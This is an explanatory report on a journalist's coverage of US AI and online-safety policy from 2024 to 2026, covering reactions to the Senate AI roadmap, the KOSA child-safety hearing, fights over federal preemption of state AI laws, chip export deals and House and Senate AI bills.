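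The roadmap's supporters liked much of what its critics regretted. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was glad that it contained no "scaremongering" and didn't call for a single AI agency. Hodan Omaar, who had taken part in the eighth forum, thought the roadmap would help the United States avoid Europe's mistakes, but she wanted a national plan to promote the use of AI as well as its development. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, promised to help "bring this roadmap to life".

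Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a generally pro-market research centre at George Mason University, welcomed the plans to train workers and measure AI's economic effects but thought the senators had been too fearful. He objected to new export controls and to the idea of classifying powerful AI systems the way the government classifies nuclear secrets, which he saw as responses to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks".

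These statements justify the headline as a description of civil society's reaction. In the article, Miller and Hendrix were more precise, writing that civil society reactions were "almost uniformly negative" with some exceptions and that some in industry had praised the roadmap. But the only company executive they quoted was Krishna, in their introduction. They disclosed that one of the critics, Courtney Radsch, sat on Tech Policy Press's board. Two weeks later, on the same website, Lau and Tolentino (2024) reported in *May 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the roadmap had broad support from technology industry groups, including TechNet, whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,300 companies.

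Frazier, writing for the legal website Lawfare, called the reactions "mixed" and described the Tech Policy Press collection as "helpful, albeit incomplete". He thought a common complaint was the lack of detail. A headline limited to civil society would have been more accurate.

### Kamala Harris's record

The future of Biden's order soon depended on the presidential election. In *Kamala Harris' Views On Tech Policy, As Told By Her Senate Record* (Miller, 2024), published that September, Miller tried to work out what the Democratic candidate might do. The party had finished its platform before Biden withdrew from the race, so it was little help. Miller searched Congress's public database for 21 terms, including "algorithm", "encryption" and "telemedicine", and listed 53 bills and resolutions that Harris had introduced or cosponsored as a senator from 2017 to 2021.

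Only two of the 53 bills are listed under AI. Both were versions of the AI in Government Act, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, which would have created a federal office to help agencies use AI. Neither received a vote in the full Senate. Harris introduced eight of the 53 herself, including two that would have made it a crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent.

The list shows which subjects she had worked on, but it is weak evidence of what she would have done about AI as president. Senators often cosponsor bills they have little to do with, and her time in the Senate ended before ChatGPT appeared. The search terms also matched bills only loosely related to technology, including one on tax credits for electric cars and another on the treatment of prisoners.

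### What became of the order and the bills

The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published on the order's first anniversary, reported that the new AI Safety Institute had signed agreements with two leading developers and begun testing major models before release. The Commerce Department had only proposed its rule on quarterly reporting. Radsch wrote in a Brookings collection of assessments (2024) that, by the administration's own account, agencies had met all 150 requirements. Another contributor, Nicol Turner Lee, warned that the order needed support from Congress to protect it from partisan politics. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as Stanford HAI, a university institute, noted when it stopped updating its tracker of the order.

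Klobuchar's election bills advanced furthest in 2024. On 15 May, the Rules Committee approved the Protect Elections bill by 9 votes to 2, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2024), an advocacy group. The committee approved her AI Transparency in Elections Act by the same margin. That bill, much like the REAL Political Ads Act, would require disclosure in political ads substantially generated by AI. The full Senate later failed to advance either bill, according to Issue One, an election reform group.

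That Congress ended in January 2025, and bills that had not passed lapsed, so their sponsors had to start again. None of the five bills in Miller's tracker had become law under its own name by August 2026. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, shows the new version of the Protect Elections bill as introduced but not passed. The only enacted law on the list is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images without the subjects' consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice.

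Schatz reintroduced the labelling bill in June 2026 with John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. It would also require that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot, according to *Bill would require clear labels on AI-made content*, from Curtis's office.

Steptoe also lists NO FAKES as merely introduced, but a revised version had already cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). The bill would make people and companies liable for distributing unauthorised replicas, and platforms liable for knowingly hosting them. The sponsors had added a way to contest takedown requests, to protect free speech. OpenAI, YouTube and the Motion Picture Association endorsed the bill.

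## How does her coverage of social media companies connect with the AI fights in Congress?

Four senators who sponsored AI bills in Miller's tracker (Klobuchar, Coons, Blackburn and Hawley) also took part in a Judiciary Committee hearing on 31 January 2024 about the sexual exploitation of children online. Miller covered the hearing for Tech Policy Press. The bill senators discussed most, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), later became part of a proposed deal to override state AI laws.

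### The January 2024 hearing

Miller followed the hearing from New York while Haajrah Gilani, a journalism student, interviewed people at the Capitol. Their podcast with Justin Hendrix, *Tech CEOs Face the US Senate on Child Safety* (Hendrix, Miller and Gilani, 2024), mixes recordings of the hearing with Miller's commentary.

KOSA would give social media companies a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to protect minors from certain harms. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who introduced the bill with Marsha Blackburn, asked the five chief executives whether they supported it, yes or no.

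| Company | Chief executive | Appeared | Answer on KOSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Voluntarily | Liked its "basic spirit", wanted to debate parts of it |
| TikTok | Shou Chew | Voluntarily | Would support it with changes |
| Snap | Evan Spiegel | Under subpoena | Yes |
| X | Linda Yaccarino | Under subpoena | Yes |
| Discord | Jason Citron | Under subpoena | Liked parts of it, wanted a national privacy standard |

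Miller said Yaccarino's answer was a surprise, as was Microsoft's endorsement of the bill the night before. Less than a week earlier, Snap had become the first member of NetChoice, a trade group that also represents Meta, TikTok and X, to endorse it.

Chris Coons asked whether any of the executives would support his Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would give researchers data for studying the harms of social media. None answered. "Let the record reflect a yawning silence," he said. Klobuchar complained that Congress had passed none of these bills in 28 years and blamed the companies' power. Miller estimated that lawmakers had held around 40 hearings on children's online safety since 2017.

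Zuckerberg got most of the questions. Miller thought this made some sense, because leaked documents and lawsuits by about 42 state attorneys general had revealed more about Meta than about its rivals. Hours before the hearing, the committee had also released Meta emails from 2021. Blackburn said they described a plan to improve users' wellbeing that Meta seemed to have set aside for other priorities. Lindsey Graham, the committee's senior Republican, said Meta had decided not to hire 45 people who could have policed its services better. He told the executives they had blood on their hands and objected that their victims could not sue them.

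Families sat behind the executives, holding photographs of people who had died. Hawley asked Zuckerberg whether he had compensated any victims and whether he would like to apologise. Zuckerberg stood, turned to the families and told them he was sorry for everything they had gone through. Todd Minor, whose 12-year-old son Matthew died in 2019 after taking part in a TikTok challenge, told Gilani that the pressure was working and that "either they comply or we're just going to keep coming".

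Miller gave her own opinions more freely here than in her written work on AI. She called Google the most notable absentee and thought the focus on Zuckerberg had let X, Discord and Snap "off the hook". Snap especially concerned her because research for a Tech Policy Press backgrounder had turned up some of the most egregious cases of child sexual abuse material spreading on its app. She thought it was valid to question TikTok's relationship with the Chinese government. Hendrix, not Miller, said that Tom Cotton's questions to Chew, a Singaporean, about membership of the Chinese Communist Party sounded like xenophobia.

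She also suspected that the senators wanted headlines to help pass KOSA. She said the bill had stalled only because Schumer hadn't scheduled a vote. That explanation leaves out the House, which would also have had to pass the bill.

### From liability to preemption

Graham's complaint about lawsuits was about Section 230, the liability shield that guests at the sixth AI forum had debated extending to AI's output. Miller returned to the law at Politico, where her November 2025 issue of Morning Tech covered the Algorithm Accountability Act, a bill from John Curtis of Utah and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. According to Miller, they wanted companies to be liable when their algorithms promote harmful posts that lead to "foreseeable bodily injury or death".

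Much of that issue dealt with preemption, which Congress had already rejected once that year. In May 2025 the House had put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into its budget bill. Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported that the ban had been shortened to five years by 1 July, when the Senate left it out. The consumer group Public Citizen estimated that the ban would have blocked at least 200 state laws, including deepfake bans and rules for self-driving vehicles. The Senate vote was 99 to 1, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *ALERT* (2025).

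In November, Trump argued that preemption was essential for beating China. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Gary Shapiro, who runs the Consumer Technology Association, welcomed his proposal to add it to the defence bill. Miller reported that Democrats were wary of overriding the states without federal rules to replace theirs. She was also early to report that more than 250 groups, including the AI Now Institute and several unions, had written to Congress asking for "meaningful federal protections" and for states to keep the power to lead on AI safety.

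Some Republicans objected too. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the effort a long shot and named governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas among those who would be hard to persuade. Congress left preemption out of the defence bill it passed in December.

On 11 December, six days before the Senate's final vote on that bill, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The draft Miller described in November would also have restricted broadband funding for states with strict rules and directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate whether state requirements violated federal consumer law. A White House official told Politico at the time that talk of an order was speculation.

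Part of the draft soon took effect. The Justice Department announced its task force in January 2026 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The department later intervened in a case against Colorado's law on AI discrimination. The state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court blocked it entirely three days later (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Colorado's lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement. In July, the FTC suggested that complying with the Colorado law might expose a company to federal liability. The administration could therefore weaken at least one state law without a vote in Congress, but it had to proceed state by state and needed a court's help.

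### Chips, budgets and a House draft

Miller's Politico work also covers what the government spends on AI and which countries may buy American chips. The November issue opened with the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington, when the Commerce Department approved the sale of 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to Humain, a Saudi AI company, and G42 of Abu Dhabi. Miller questioned how much of the week's news was new. Qualcomm, for example, had announced an engineering centre to support a Saudi project it had already introduced in May. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Miller's colleague Cheyenne Haslett that such deals gave leverage to an authoritarian government with strong links to China.

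In January 2026, Miller, John Hendel and John Hewitt Jones wrote "What the three-bill funding package means for tech", a Politico story that Lau and colleagues included in their reading list. According to the roundup, that year's spending bills largely rejected Trump's requested cuts to science. The bills included $30 million for a pilot of the shared AI research resource that the Senate roadmap had recommended Congress formally establish, and up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models.

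*Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws* (Wendler, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026), a Politico story of 4 June that Miller co-wrote, reported a proposal for a much larger sum for CAISI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were about to release a 269-page draft bill that would authorise $300 million for the office over three years. CAISI would ensure that the leading developers met new safety requirements.

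Those developers would have to publish safety plans, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, or face fines of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The draft would bar states for three years from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models, suspending safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how AI is used and apply their general privacy, civil rights and consumer laws. The draft was much narrower than the 2025 ban, and it offered federal rules in place of the state ones.

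Preemption still drew the fiercest criticism. Wendler, Bordelon, Miller and Lee Hill reported that state lawmakers in Massachusetts and New York had warned Trahan against it, and that Ted Lieu and Sam Liccardo, two Democrats who might have been expected to help, had balked. One safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

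Trahan argued that the alternative was worse. Later in June, the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew both from public use until the government relented. Trahan complained that appointees were deciding company by company who could have the newest models: "No law. No process. No oversight."

The Politico story relied on more than a dozen people familiar with the draft, and the politicians' later actions support part of its account. Two anonymous sources said four other House members, whom the story named, would sign on. All four were among the sponsors when Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July.

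### Online safety laws in return for preemption

By then it was hard to keep social media and AI apart. In January 2026, X users had got the platform's built-in chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. By some analyses, it made more than 6,700 an hour at its peak. Lau and colleagues wrote that, for many experts, this exposed a gap in the law: as part of a social platform, Grok came under rules for removing harmful content afterwards, but no AI safety rule had required X to prevent it. The Senate quickly and unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill against AI-enabled sexual exploitation, and sent it to the House.

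Four days after the Obernolte–Trahan draft came out, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was negotiating a different bargain. It would support some of Congress's technology priorities if Congress overrode some state AI laws. A spokesperson said Blackburn was leading the talks. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House's offer included support for KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and federal age verification. Blackburn had sponsored the first two.

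Both bargains offered preemption in exchange for different concessions. Under the House draft, AI developers would accept new safety duties. The White House proposal mainly included laws on social media, deepfakes and age checks, so it offered less to people worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

The exchange could give KOSA's supporters a law they had sought for years and give technology companies relief from what they call a patchwork of state rules. Nguyen's *Big Tech's last-ditch push for federal AI preemption before midterm elections* described lobbyists trying to get preemption passed before the elections, which could give Democrats control of Congress.

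Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, made a separate case for national rules on children's safety. He pointed out that courts had blocked most state laws on the subject. In a one-page summary, the Office of Congressman Guthrie (2026) called for a national standard that would survive a First Amendment challenge and also cover AI chatbots. This is a reason to pass a children's law, but it doesn't explain why such a law should come with limits on state AI laws.

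Critics had anticipated the deal during the fight over the defence bill, when the conservative news site The Daily Signal asked in *Don’t Let Big Tech Hold America’s Kids Hostage* whether Republican leaders were using child safety as leverage to deregulate AI. It cited a Politico Pro report that Capitol Hill insiders saw the children's bills as a way to get safety advocates to stop opposing preemption, but still told campaigners to welcome the attention because politics "can't wait for pure motives". The Tech Oversight Project rejected preemption outright, calling it "AI amnesty".

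Stan reported that free speech groups objected to the June offer for other reasons. Age verification is probably one of them. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a youth group's fight against a Texas law that makes app stores check ages. The group argued that such rules burden the speech and privacy of every internet user.

In July, some bereaved parents from ParentsSOS asked the Senate Commerce Committee to mark up KOSA as written, keeping both the duty of care and the language protecting state laws. The House had already passed a different bill, Guthrie's KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) identified the duty of care as the main difference between the two chambers' proposals. Even with White House support, KOSA's sponsors would have to settle that difference first.

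Another White House deal that month added to some parents' distrust. It let Meta and Google send lower-level executives to a Senate hearing on child safety instead of their chief executives. In return, the administration backed a sextortion bill named after James Woods, who died by suicide at 17 after someone blackmailed him on Instagram. His parents said the bill was "never intended to become a political bargaining chip" and called on Zuckerberg to testify.

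### After the June proposals

A Senate draft in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters. Blumenthal had asked five social media executives to accept the same legal idea, a duty of care, in 2024.

McDaniel (2026) reported that month in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI, but that the process was likely to be slow. By the end of September, the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a fairly weak one on AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026). That fits the June Politico story, which called the Obernolte–Trahan draft the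 last realistic chance for federal AI rules before the elections.

On 19 November, after the elections, a second bipartisan group in the House published an outline for AI safety legislation. Its members were Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) described the legislation as sweeping.
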